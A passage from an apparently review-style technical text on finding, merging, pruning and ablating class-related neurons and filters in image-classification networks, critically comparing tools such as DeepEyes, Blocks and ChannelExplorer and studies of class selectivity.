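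They also checked their selectivity measure on this layer by removing the filters selective for each class in turn. Accuracy on images of that class fell sharply, and it rose when they kept only those filters. The rise is hard to interpret because they tested each network on images of one class only. A network with only its dog filters will probably classify more images as dogs, which raises its accuracy on dogs even if it now mistakes many cats for dogs.

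### Flagging useless filters during training

A designer who waits until training has finished to examine a network may waste days on a poor design. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool for examining layers during training.

DeepEyes first shows which layers are stable enough to inspect. For each image patch in a sample, it divides each filter's activation by the layer's total and calculates the perplexity, which is roughly the number of filters that respond to the patch. With four filters, activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a perplexity of 1, and four equal activations have a perplexity of 4. When the distribution of these values stops changing during training, the layer has probably learned a stable set of patterns.

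The designer then looks for filters that never respond strongly and filters that respond strongly to every patch. DeepEyes counts a response as strong if it exceeds half of the highest activation in the layer. A filter that always exceeds this threshold may still be useful, because its activation could vary with the class.

DeepEyes also draws a map of the filters based on how much their activations overlap on the sampled patches. This extends the 2016 neuron maps to convolutional layers. Pezzotti and colleagues avoided class averages because these work poorly in early layers.

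The researchers tried the tool on a standard MNIST network with two convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters, a fully connected layer of 500 neurons and an output layer. After 100 training steps, ten of the 20 filters in the first layer had very low activations, and several others responded strongly to everything. The fully connected layer contained dead and duplicate neurons. They reduced the first layer to ten filters and the fully connected layer to 100 neurons. Both the original and the smaller network reached 98.2% accuracy after 2,000 steps.

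Pezzotti and colleagues used DeepEyes to identify a layer they could remove from a network that detects dividing cell nuclei in images of tumour tissue. The network had four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and an output layer. DeepEyes plotted image patches by the activations entering the fully connected layer, and the two classes were already well separated, so they removed that layer and connected the last convolutional layer directly to the output. Accuracy stayed at 95.9%.

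The team that built the network told the researchers it had reached the same design after several "blind modifications". This supports the edit, since two teams arrived at it independently. It also shows that a designer could find the edit by trial and error.

### Removing or merging similar neurons automatically

Garcia and colleagues leave the decision to a designer because no exact threshold makes two filters redundant. Automatic pruning methods choose a threshold anyway, or a target size for the layer. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, use a simple version in networks that generate images:

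1. For each neuron in a layer, find the neuron whose activations are most similar to its own, measured by cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity is above a threshold, remove one of the two at random.
3. Retrain the remaining network, then repeat.

The choice of similarity measure matters here as much as for clustering. In the invented layer, S and T have the highest cosine similarity, at 0.82, because both are active on images 3 to 6. With a threshold of 0.8, the method would remove one of them at random, so it could remove S, which separates class A perfectly, and keep T, which carries no information. Correlation subtracts each neuron's average first, so it would pair S with R instead.

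Many methods compare the filters' weights rather than their activations. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) scores a filter by its average similarity to all the others in its layer. This can hide a duplicate, because in a layer of 64 filters, a filter with one exact copy and a similarity of zero to the other 62 would average only 1/63, or about 0.02. Researchers haven't settled on a measure, and *SPRUNN* (2026) describes existing similarity criteria as limited in finding truly redundant filters.

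Removing a duplicate neuron also removes its contribution to the next layer. Suppose two neurons both output 2, and a later neuron gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.7. That neuron receives 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 from the pair, but only 1 if the second neuron is removed. Merging avoids this loss by replacing the pair with one neuron whose outgoing weight is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2.

Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) merge whole clusters in this way in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*. Their method, model folding, uses K-Means to group neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, then replaces each group with its average. Averaging weakens the signal unless the neurons are perfectly correlated. If two neurons' signals each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is *r*, their average has a variance of (1 + *r*)/2, or 0.75 when *r* is 0.5. Model folding therefore rescales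 the merged neurons to restore the original variance.

*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang et al., 2026) proves that merging neurons can preserve the weights at least as well as pruning if it keeps one more neuron. A designer can keep the same neurons as pruning, unchanged, and merge all the others into one. The average of the merged neurons' weights is at least as close to the original weights as the zeros that pruning would leave. In tests on more than 1,000 trained networks, merging usually gave higher accuracy than removing the neurons with the smallest weights, though pruning occasionally did better. The advantage of merging was largest at moderate to high compression.

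Similar weights may be a better guide than similar activations to which neurons to merge. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, compared the two in ten MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. When they removed most of the neurons, clustering by weights preserved accuracy better than clustering by activations. Activations were more useful in the next step, calculating the weights of each merged neuron. These results may not hold for ReLU networks, since all ten networks used sigmoid activations.

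### What random removal achieves

To show that a neuron group guided an edit well, a researcher has to compare the edit with removing the same number of neurons at random. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, describes random pruning of individual weights as a control for more principled methods. Neither Garcia and colleagues nor Pezzotti and colleagues report such a control. The control matters less for dead filters, since removing a filter that always outputs zero can't change the prediction.

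*REACH* (2026) compares four ways of choosing which filters to keep in a network that estimates how radio signals change on their way to or from vehicles. The researchers kept 96 filters in every block, choosing them at random as a control, by the size of their weights, by an estimate of how much their removal would raise the loss, or by a relevance score meant to explain the network. They retrained each smaller network for 60 epochs and repeated the test three times for each method. The average increase in error was between 0.18 and 0.49 decibels for all four methods, or roughly 4% to 12%, and the relevance score gave no advantage. The experiment shows that the choice of filters can matter little after long retraining, although this network isn't a classifier and none of the methods groups similar neurons.

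Classifiers can similarly recover from the removal of neurons. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes tests on CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet. The researchers divided neurons into ten bands by the size of their weights, removed one band at a time and retrained the network for 20 epochs, with ten random removals as controls. When they removed the band with the largest weights from two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, and didn't recover. When they removed any other band, accuracy recovered and sometimes exceeded its original level.

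A small gain can follow even random choices. *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the similarity between activations to decide at each step whether to remove filters or whole layers. As a control, the researchers made that decision at random and averaged three runs on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Reduction in arithmetic with random choices | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 55.83% | +0.12 points |
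| ResNet-44 | 69.74% | +0.21 points |
| ResNet-56 | 69.64% | +0.19 points |

The similarity-based choices allowed the researchers to prune further before accuracy began to fall. But stable or slightly higher accuracy after pruning and retraining, which is what Garcia and colleagues found, is weak evidence that a method chose the right parts to remove.

The choice of what to remove matters much more without retraining. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025), removing random weights from a trained ImageNet classifier severely reduced its accuracy, while the results of several informed methods differed by only about two percentage points. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that in language models, the differences between pruning methods shrink once the remaining weights can adapt, and disappear as the models get larger.

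Garcia and colleagues retrained for only one epoch and kept the edited layers frozen, so their choice of filters may have mattered more than it would have after long retraining. As a control, they could have tested 20 random picks from the 4,368 ways to keep five of 16 filters, which would have taken only 20 epochs on a small network.

### Who tested the tools

Most of the people who tested these tools had helped make them. All the CNNVis experts had helped develop it, and half were co-authors. The expert who diagnosed the failed training run had designed the base network, and so knew it better than most users would. Garcia and colleagues mention no users from outside their team. Pezzotti and colleagues themselves edited the networks, and the only outside opinion they report on the results is from the builders of the tumour network.

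Enthusiastic comments from such users are good evidence that a tool suits the people who designed it, but they do little to show that other designers would build better networks with it. One CNNVis expert said the tool helps to find a suitable design "more quickly", but Liu and colleagues didn't time anyone working with or without it.

None of the three studies had a separate group of designers work on the same networks without the tool. The builders of the tumour network come closest to such a group, and they found the same design by trial and error. DeepEyes therefore saved time at most in that case, and Pezzotti and colleagues don't report how long either team took.

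A fairer trial would give two groups of designers, one with the tool and one without, the same faulty networks and the same amount of time. The researchers would compare the resulting networks on images that neither group had used. They would also need to record failed edits. Garcia and colleagues undo edits that lower accuracy but don't report how many they undid, so their successes don't show how often a pattern in the maps leads to a good edit.

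## Changing the training data and the training objective

A designer can also keep the same layers and change the training images or the penalty that training minimises. The only improvement that Rauber and colleagues measured in 2016 came from new training images, an idea they got from their map of images rather than their map of neurons.

### Edge-filtered house numbers

The image projection for SVHN had separated dark digits from light ones within most classes. This difference is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, so Rauber and colleagues expected the network to do better without it. They converted each image to greyscale, blurred it slightly and applied the Sobel operator, an edge filter. At each pixel, the operator estimates how fast the brightness changes from left to right (*g*ₓ) and from top to bottom (*g*ᵧ). The pixel's new value is

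√(*g*ₓ² + *g*ᵧ²)

Swapping light and dark reverses the signs of *g*ₓ and *g*ᵧ, but squaring removes the signs. A dark 3 on a light background and its photographic negative therefore give the same edge image.

Rauber and colleagues then trained both of their designs on the edge images, without changing any layers.

| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, edge images | Gain in points | Extra test images correct, of 26,032 |
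|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 77.38% | 81.34% | 3.96 | 1,030 |
| Convolutional | 93.76% | 94.41% | 0.65 | 169 |

Edge filtering removed about 18% of the fully connected network's errors and 10% of the convolutional network's. The convolutional network had fewer errors to correct, and its filters can learn to detect edges without help.

The new image projections no longer showed two clusters per class, which supports the researchers' explanation. But edge filtering also discards colour and evens out lighting, so some of the gain may have come from those changes. Inverting the light-on-dark images so that every digit was dark on light would have tested the explanation more directly. Other researchers already knew that a related step, local contrast normalization, sometimes improved accuracy on SVHN, but they had not linked it to light and dark digits.

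Rauber and colleagues proposed two uses for the neuron groups but tried neither. A designer could look for a class with no specialised neurons in a layer, since their absence might explain poor accuracy on that class. A designer could also compare neuron maps to study dropout, which is supposed to stop neurons from depending too much on one another. Even the researchers' finding about neuron 460, the partial detector of threes, depended on the image projection.

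### Class-ordered response maps

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) describes Blocks, a visual tool for finding groups of similar classes and the neurons that respond to them. Its response map is a coloured grid that shows how each neuron responds to each class, with one row per class and one column per neuron. The rows follow a class hierarchy, in which birds belong to animals and animals to natural objects, so related classes are next to each other. A neuron that detects a feature common to birds shows up as a bright band across the bird rows.

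To find the neurons most relevant to a group of classes *G*, Blocks sorts the columns by a ratio:

*R* = (lower quartile of the neuron's responses to images in *G*) / (upper quartile of its responses to all other images)

A filter's response to an image is the sum of its activation map. Suppose the response is at least 6 for three quarters of vehicle photographs and at most 2 for three quarters of all other photographs. The ratio is then 6/2 = 3. Using quartiles prevents a few extreme images from determining the ranking, but a neuron that has zero response to more than a quarter of the group's images scores zero, however strongly it responds to the rest. A partial detector such as neuron 460 would therefore probably rank low for threes.

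Alsallakh and colleagues used the ratio to look for detectors of wheeled vehicles in GoogLeNet. They found none in an early layer and several in a later one. Some neurons that respond to vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, because they detect a pose that the two groups share. No neuron responded much more to devices than to other images. A missing group detector isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers think devices vary so much that the network learns separate features for each class.

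They also trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of activations for each class, on the activations of one layer at a time. Early layers separated the broadest groups of classes almost as well as the output layer did, while narrow groups required deeper layers. This is consistent with the absence of vehicle detectors in the early layer, because a linear classifier can combine many neurons that aren't selective on their own.

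The small number of groups can't fully explain the result, although fewer groups are always easier to tell apart. In the trained ImageNet classifiers that Alsallakh and colleagues examined, more than 98% of errors stayed within either natural objects or artefacts. A random split of the classes into two halves would have kept only about half of the errors within a half. The broad groups also appeared early in training, with AlexNet already confusing classes mostly within them after a single epoch.

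Blocks also led Alsallakh and colleagues to recommend changes to the training images. When they gave GoogLeNet greyscale photographs, its precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruit but only 3 for wheeled vehicles. One of the four neurons most relevant to strawberries detects red objects, and the network often misclassified unripe strawberries, which don't activate that neuron. They recommended adding greyscale or more varied photographs of the affected classes, but didn't retrain a network to test this.

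### Temporary branches in AlexNet

The researchers tested a change to the training objective by attaching small extra classifiers, or branches, to AlexNet's convolutional layers. The first layer's branch had to sort images into three broad groups, and later branches had to sort them into more. For each layer, they chose groups that its activations already separated well.

During training, each branch added a penalty for assigning an image to the wrong group. The resulting gradient adjusted the branch's layer and the layers before it. The researchers removed the branches after training, so the finished network was no larger than an ordinary AlexNet.

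| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet trained with branches | 34.33% | 13.02% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class isn't among its top five predictions. The branches reduced top-1 error by about a fifth and top-5 error by about a third. These are the largest accuracy gains from any of the visual tools.

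In a 2018 abstract, *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks*, the same researchers suggest that the branches help because a network that must also recognise a bear as a mammal has to learn features that mammals share, so it relies less on backgrounds such as snow. The branches also send gradients directly into the early layers, which speeds up training.

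Other designs use the same idea. *B-CNN* (2017) keeps its branches after training, so it can label a mouse as natural, as a small mammal and as a mouse. *HCL-FF* (2026) trains each layer with its own penalty, assigning broad class groups to shallow layers and narrower ones to deeper layers.

Alsallakh and colleagues attribute AlexNet's whole improvement to the class hierarchy. Their experiment can't establish this, because the branches introduced class groups and extra gradients together. Two more training runs would have separated the effects. One would keep the number and sizes of the groups but assign classes to them at random. The other would have the branches predict all 1,000 classes. The researchers report neither run. A designer can conclude that these branches greatly reduced AlexNet's error, but not that choosing groups of similar classes was necessary.

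The groups also came more from the confusion patterns and the linear classifiers than from any grouping of neurons. Even if the choice of groups was essential to the gain, the gain would mainly be evidence for studying which classes a layer confuses.

### What arbitrary class groups do elsewhere

Experiments on other networks give mixed evidence about whether the groups matter. In *The Shallow End* (2016), extra outputs without class groups reduced ResNet-50's top-1 error only from 22.85% to 22.34%. AlexNet's much larger gain may therefore have depended on the groups. However, ResNet-50 has shortcut connections that already carry gradients to its early layers, so AlexNet might benefit more than ResNet-50 from extra outputs of any kind.

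The network in *Hierarchical Auxiliary Learning* (Cha, Kim and Lee, 2019) receives the image's correct group as an input. Dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 by label number reduced its error from 6.81% to 3.30%, while dividing them into transport and animals only reduced it to 6.46%. The division by label number is arbitrary, but it puts cats and dogs in different groups, and also cars and trucks, so the input settles some of the hardest choices. Separating transport from animals helps much less, because the network rarely confuses them anyway. AlexNet's branches have to predict the group, so this result is only weak evidence that arbitrary groups would work better for them.

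*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) describes a closer test, with two penalties that use a class hierarchy but no branches. The researchers trained networks on photographs of 1,010 species, using either the real hierarchy or a randomised one. Networks trained with the random hierarchy were much worse at keeping their mistakes within the classes it treated as related. Yet for several settings their top-1 error was lower than with the real hierarchy, so a penalty based on similar classes doesn't automatically improve ordinary accuracy.

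*SEAL* (2025) tested random groups in a different task, sorting images into both known and new categories. Replacing the correct broad labels with random ones reduced accuracy on bird species from 66.2% to 30.3%. In image search, *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (2026) reports that a real hierarchy scored 0.168 higher than a shuffled one in mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is higher when a search finds images from the same broad group, so it favours training on the real groups. None of these experiments can replace the missing AlexNet run.

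### What ChannelExplorer changed

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a more recent tool for comparing activations in each layer of an image network. The tool reduces each filter's activation map to one number, such as the sum of all values above a threshold. One view plots images with similar activations close together. Another shows how many of their most active filters two images share. A third is a grid of filters and images, with the filters whose activations differ most between classes at the top.

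The researchers argue that Blocks isn't suitable for many larger modern networks because their early layers detect basic features instead of classifying. This is a reasonable warning against forcing class groups onto early layers, but the researchers didn't test it by training a network with branches. AlexNet's early layers also detect basic features, such as edges and textures, and Alsallakh and colleagues found that these features are enough to separate broad groups of classes.

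Two of the tool's four published uses changed a network.

| Use | Change to a network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding subclasses | Retrained the last layer of InceptionV3 for 1,002 classes instead of 1,000 | Same accuracy and speed |
| Finding mislabelled images | None | Found tigers labelled as tiger cats |
| Finding filters that contribute little | Removed the lowest-ranked 74% of filters | Same mean average precision; 12.1% faster on an ordinary processor |
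| Comparing images inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator | None | Natural and urban scenes formed separate clusters |

For the first use, the researchers noticed that photographs of oxen formed two clusters, musk oxen and bulls, and that photographs of bison also formed two, one with cold surroundings and one with hot. They made each cluster a separate class. The network can now give more specific answers, but it isn't more accurate. Splitting the bison by their surroundings may even lead it to rely on snow, the kind of shortcut that AlexNet's branches were meant to discourage.

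The second change shows that many of the network's filters were not needed. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compared their method with two standard ones that remove weights or filters by size, regardless of class, and found similar accuracy. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that sorting filters by class differences preserves accuracy better, although the researchers say sorting gives more control over which classes lose accuracy.

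The researchers also asked nine graduate students to use the tool to identify filters that activate wrongly. Removing all the filters the students chose left performance unchanged. If those filters had been misleading the network, accuracy should have risen, so they were probably just unnecessary. When the students looked for layers to retrain, their answers varied widely, and the researchers acknowledge that the tool can only narrow a fault to a range of places.

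### Filters that learn to serve one class

A designer can build class-related neurons into a network instead of looking for them after training. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) does this in the last convolutional layer. The method adds a gate for every filter and class, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the filter's activation when the training image belongs to that class. If a filter has gates of 1 for cars, 0.3 for trucks and 0 for everything else, an activation of 10 stays 10 for a car, but becomes 3 for a truck and 0 for any other image.

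The network learns the gates along with its weights, by minimising

(penalty without gates) + *λ*₁ × (penalty with gates) + *λ*₂ × (excess of the gates' total over a limit)

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, and the limit keeps most of the others near 0. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used the gates in one epoch out of three. They don't use them on test images, because choosing the right gates requires knowing the class.

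The gates affect the filters even during training steps that don't use them. With gates, only the car filters are open on images of cars, so the output layer learns to associate those filters with cars. Without gates, a car filter that fires on an image of a bird pushes the prediction towards "car", and training reduces that response.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy with gated training | Accuracy with ordinary training |
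|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.92% | 91.69% |
| Six animals from PASCAL VOC | ResNet-152 | 85.18% | 84.47% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 67.84% | 69.76% |

The two gains are 23 images out of 10,000 and 12 out of 1,700, so they may be due to chance. The loss on ImageNet is larger. The layer used there has 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and each filter's gates add up to about 1.6 on average. Each class therefore has less than one fully open filter on average, which could explain the lower accuracy.

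Liang and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on the filters assigned to each class. When they removed the filters with an airplane gate above 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise airplanes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that were most active on airplanes, because other filters could make up for the loss. A filter's class in the gated network therefore shows what the network needs it for.

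### Assigning every neuron before training

*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) assigns a fixed class to every neuron in every layer before training begins. Each neuron still receives input from neurons of all classes. The method is based on Hebbian learning and doesn't use gradients. Hebbian learning changes a connection according to the product of the activities at its two ends.

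For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. In each layer, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest outputs among the neurons of each class, whether positive or negative, and sets the others to zero.
2. It scores each class by averaging the squares of the outputs it kept in each layer and adding up the averages. The class with the highest score is the prediction.
3. It compares the score of the correct class, *S*₁, with the highest score of any wrong class, *S*₂, by computing (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/(*S*₁ + *S*₂). If this margin is large enough, it skips the image.
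4. Otherwise, it reinforces the connections into active neurons of the correct class and suppresses those into active neurons of that wrong class.

For MNIST, the network updates its weights only when the margin is below the required 0.1. Scores of 6 and 4 give a margin of 0.2, so the weights stay the same, while scores of 5.2 and 4.8 give 0.04, so the weights change. If a connection has an input of 2 and an output of 3, the product is 6 for a neuron of the correct class and −6 for one of the wrong class. The method combines this product with a running average of earlier products and uses only the sign of the result to choose the direction of the weight change. Another term, based on the neuron's squared output, stops the weights from growing too large.

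The network averaged 98.14% accuracy on MNIST over four runs, using three fully connected layers of 2,560 neurons. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 80.69% with three convolutional layers of 1,280 filters. A slightly different update rule gave almost the same results.

Loverich doesn't train the same layers with gradients, so how much accuracy the method loses is unknown. Rauber and colleagues trained the same two types of network with gradients and reached 98.52% on MNIST and 79.19% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-20 in Liang and colleagues' experiments reached 91.69% on CIFAR-10, 11 points above Loverich's network. All these networks have different designs, so the gaps can't be attributed to the class assignments.

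Loverich also measured how well each layer's scores identify the class on their own.

| Layers used for the score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.93% | 11.19% |
| Second | 91.61% | 32.56% |
| Third | 98.08% | 72.01% |
| All three | 98.14% | 80.69% |

On CIFAR-10, the first layer alone is barely more accurate than guessing, which would give 10%. Its filters had assigned classes throughout training, but that didn't make them detectors of those classes. Comparing the activity of the "cat" filters with that of the "dog" filters is almost no help in telling which animal is in the picture. Still, adding the first two layers' scores to the third layer's raises accuracy by almost nine points.

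## Testing class roles by removing neurons and altering training

Ablation directly tests how much a network's predictions depend on a neuron or a group of neurons. Researchers switch off the neurons, usually by setting their outputs to zero, then run the same images again and measure how far accuracy falls or the loss rises. Activations alone don't show this dependence, because a neuron can separate a class perfectly and still have no effect on the predictions if later layers don't use its output.

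### What removing a neuron can reveal

Suppose the layer after the five invented neurons computes the score for class A as P + Q + R, with zero weight on S and T. The network predicts A whenever this score is above 1.

| Neurons removed | Scores of images 1 and 2 | Images of A recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 2 of 2 |
| S | 5, 5 | 2 of 2 |
| R | 3, 3 | 2 of 2 |
| P and Q | 2, 2 | 2 of 2 |
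| P and R | 0, 3 | 1 of 2 |
| P, Q and R | 0, 0 | 0 of 2 |

S separates class A perfectly, but removing it has no effect because the network doesn't use it. Removing R causes no errors either, although R adds to the score of every image of A, because P and Q are enough without it. So a neuron whose removal does no harm may be unused, or other neurons may compensate for its loss, and removing one neuron at a time can't distinguish these cases. The effects of removing neurons also aren't additive. Removing P or R alone causes no errors, but removing both makes the network misclassify image 1.

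The result can also depend on what replaces the missing activation. Suppose another network predicts A whenever S is below 1. If S is set to zero, the network predicts A for every image, so accuracy falls on B and C. Setting S to its average of 1.33 means the network never predicts A, so accuracy falls on A instead. In convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that zeros did much less damage than averages, and they used zeros from then on. Amjad and colleagues also used zeros, but in a few of their fully connected networks averages did slightly less damage.

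### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective neurons matter more than others. They removed one neuron or filter at a time from a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50. They then compared each neuron's class selectivity index with how much removing it raised the loss on test images, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values.

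On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the effect of removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. The correlation would be close to 1 if the most selective neurons mattered most. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results, so the index's known weaknesses probably don't explain them.

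Removing neurons at random can help a designer compare networks. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 combinations of training settings, and measured how well each network kept its accuracy as they removed more filters. This robustness had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on test images. In random samples of 48 settings, the most robust setting was among the five most accurate 83% of the time. The method doesn't need a separate set of test images, but it doesn't use neuron groups.

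### Damage to single classes

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They argued that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a unit, because a network with hundreds of classes can fail badly on one while its average accuracy barely changes. They removed single filters from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and measured accuracy on each class separately.

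Removing the bed detector lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%. A loss of 23 percentage points on one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so these results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues.

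The largest of 365 changes will always look large next to the average, even if the changes are random. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of filters. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated the activations back. The largest loss on any class was smaller than when they removed a single filter, so the damage from removing single filters isn't just what any removal would cause.

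The researchers also tested how many filters a class depends on. For each class, they repeatedly took out the filter whose removal hurt that class most. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28% after five removals and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random filters made almost no difference. The comparison with random filters makes the result look stronger than it is, because they chose each filter for the damage it did. The test still shows that a few filters can be very important for a class.

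The evidence is mixed on whether selectivity identifies these filters. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class a filter's removal would hurt most, using the filter's selectivity for each class. Trained on filters from three copies of AlexNet and tested on two others, it was right for 38% of the filters, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses among 365 classes. However, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, give a correlation of only about −0.22 between a neuron's selectivity and its largest single-class loss. The correlation is negative because a loss counts as a negative change. Squared, it means selectivity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that loss. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

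A neuron's class preferences therefore predict fairly well which class its removal would hurt most, but they are a poor guide to how severe the damage would be.

### Redundancy and joint effects

Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of fully connected networks by mutual information with the class, then removed more and more of them, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking. They removed neurons cumulatively to reduce the problem of remaining neurons compensating for removed ones. They averaged the results over 50 networks each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 35 for CIFAR-10.

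When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each of several groups reverses when the groups are combined.

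| Layer | Mutual information with the class | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 bits | 2 points |
| First | 0.3 bits | 4 points |
| Second | 0.6 bits | 0.2 points |
| Second | 0.8 bits | 0.4 points |

Within each layer, more informative neurons matter more. Across the whole network, they seem to matter less, because the second layer's neurons are both more informative and easier to replace.

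Amjad and colleagues attribute the earlier negative result to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalization may account for some of the difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and the relationship was also weak in the networks Amjad and colleagues trained with it.

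The same experiments show how much redundancy a layer can contain. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, the network could still classify images until the researchers had removed about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. The third hidden layer had only about 70 active neurons out of 250, and removing the other 180 made almost no difference.

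Ranking neurons one at a time can also favour a single class. If one class is especially easy to recognise, the top-ranked neurons may all be selective for it, and keeping only those would leave the network unable to tell the other classes apart. The ranking could also discard two neurons that are informative only in combination.

### Penalising or rewarding selectivity during training

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses neurons that it had during training. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by adding a term to the penalty that training minimises:

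(usual penalty) − *α* × (average class selectivity index)

Averaging within each convolutional layer first, and then across layers, keeps wide layers from dominating. The added term penalizes selectivity when *α* is negative and rewards it when *α* is positive. With *α* = −1, lowering the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the total penalty by 0.13 if the usual penalty stays the same.

The table gives the results of lowering selectivity, with 20 networks trained for each setting. One of the datasets is Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

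| Network and dataset | Average selectivity index | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
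| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. ResNet-18 became significantly less accurate even at the weakest setting, *α* = 0.1, and its accuracy fell to about 25% at *α* = 5. More class-selective neurons therefore don't necessarily make a network better.

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing any information about the classes. For example, raising all of a neuron's activations by the same amount would lower its index without harming the network. A network could also spread selectivity over combinations of neurons, which the index wouldn't measure.

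Leavitt and Morcos confirmed with a second measure that selectivity had fallen. They also compared layers using canonical correlation analysis, a method that ignores rotations, changes of scale and added constants. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than shift or rotate the activations. Finally, they searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum of its neurons. The selectivity of this sum also fell as the penalty became stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The networks therefore probably became less selective, but the evidence is weakest for late layers, where class-related groups are clearest.

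### Selective neurons in early training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selective neurons even if they are often unnecessary. They tracked ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's blocks of layers during the first epoch. It fell quickly in the first three blocks over the next few epochs, but stayed high in the last.

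At several points in training, the researchers removed filters from one block at a time, either in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, or at random. In the first and third blocks, removing selective filters did more damage in the early epochs than later on, while the damage from random removal stayed about the same. The pattern was less clear in the second block. In all three blocks, random removal did more damage than selective removal, even in the early epochs. In the last block, selective removal did more damage than random removal throughout training.

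Ranadive and colleagues also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three blocks, with *α* = −20. Networks that had the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate at the end of training, while those that had it only after one to five epochs did almost as well as ordinary networks. They concluded that selective neurons are necessary early in training and that those in the finished network's earlier blocks are mostly left over from that stage.

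The damage clearly occurs early in training, but it may result from the penalty's size rather than from the loss of selectivity. Before a network has learned anything, its ordinary loss on 1,000 classes is about 6.9, the value for guessing. With *α* = −20 and an average selectivity index of 0.3, the extra term would be 6, which could interfere with early learning simply because of its size. At *α* = −1, the starting time made little difference. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also reduced accuracy. A control with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the activations would help separate the two explanations.

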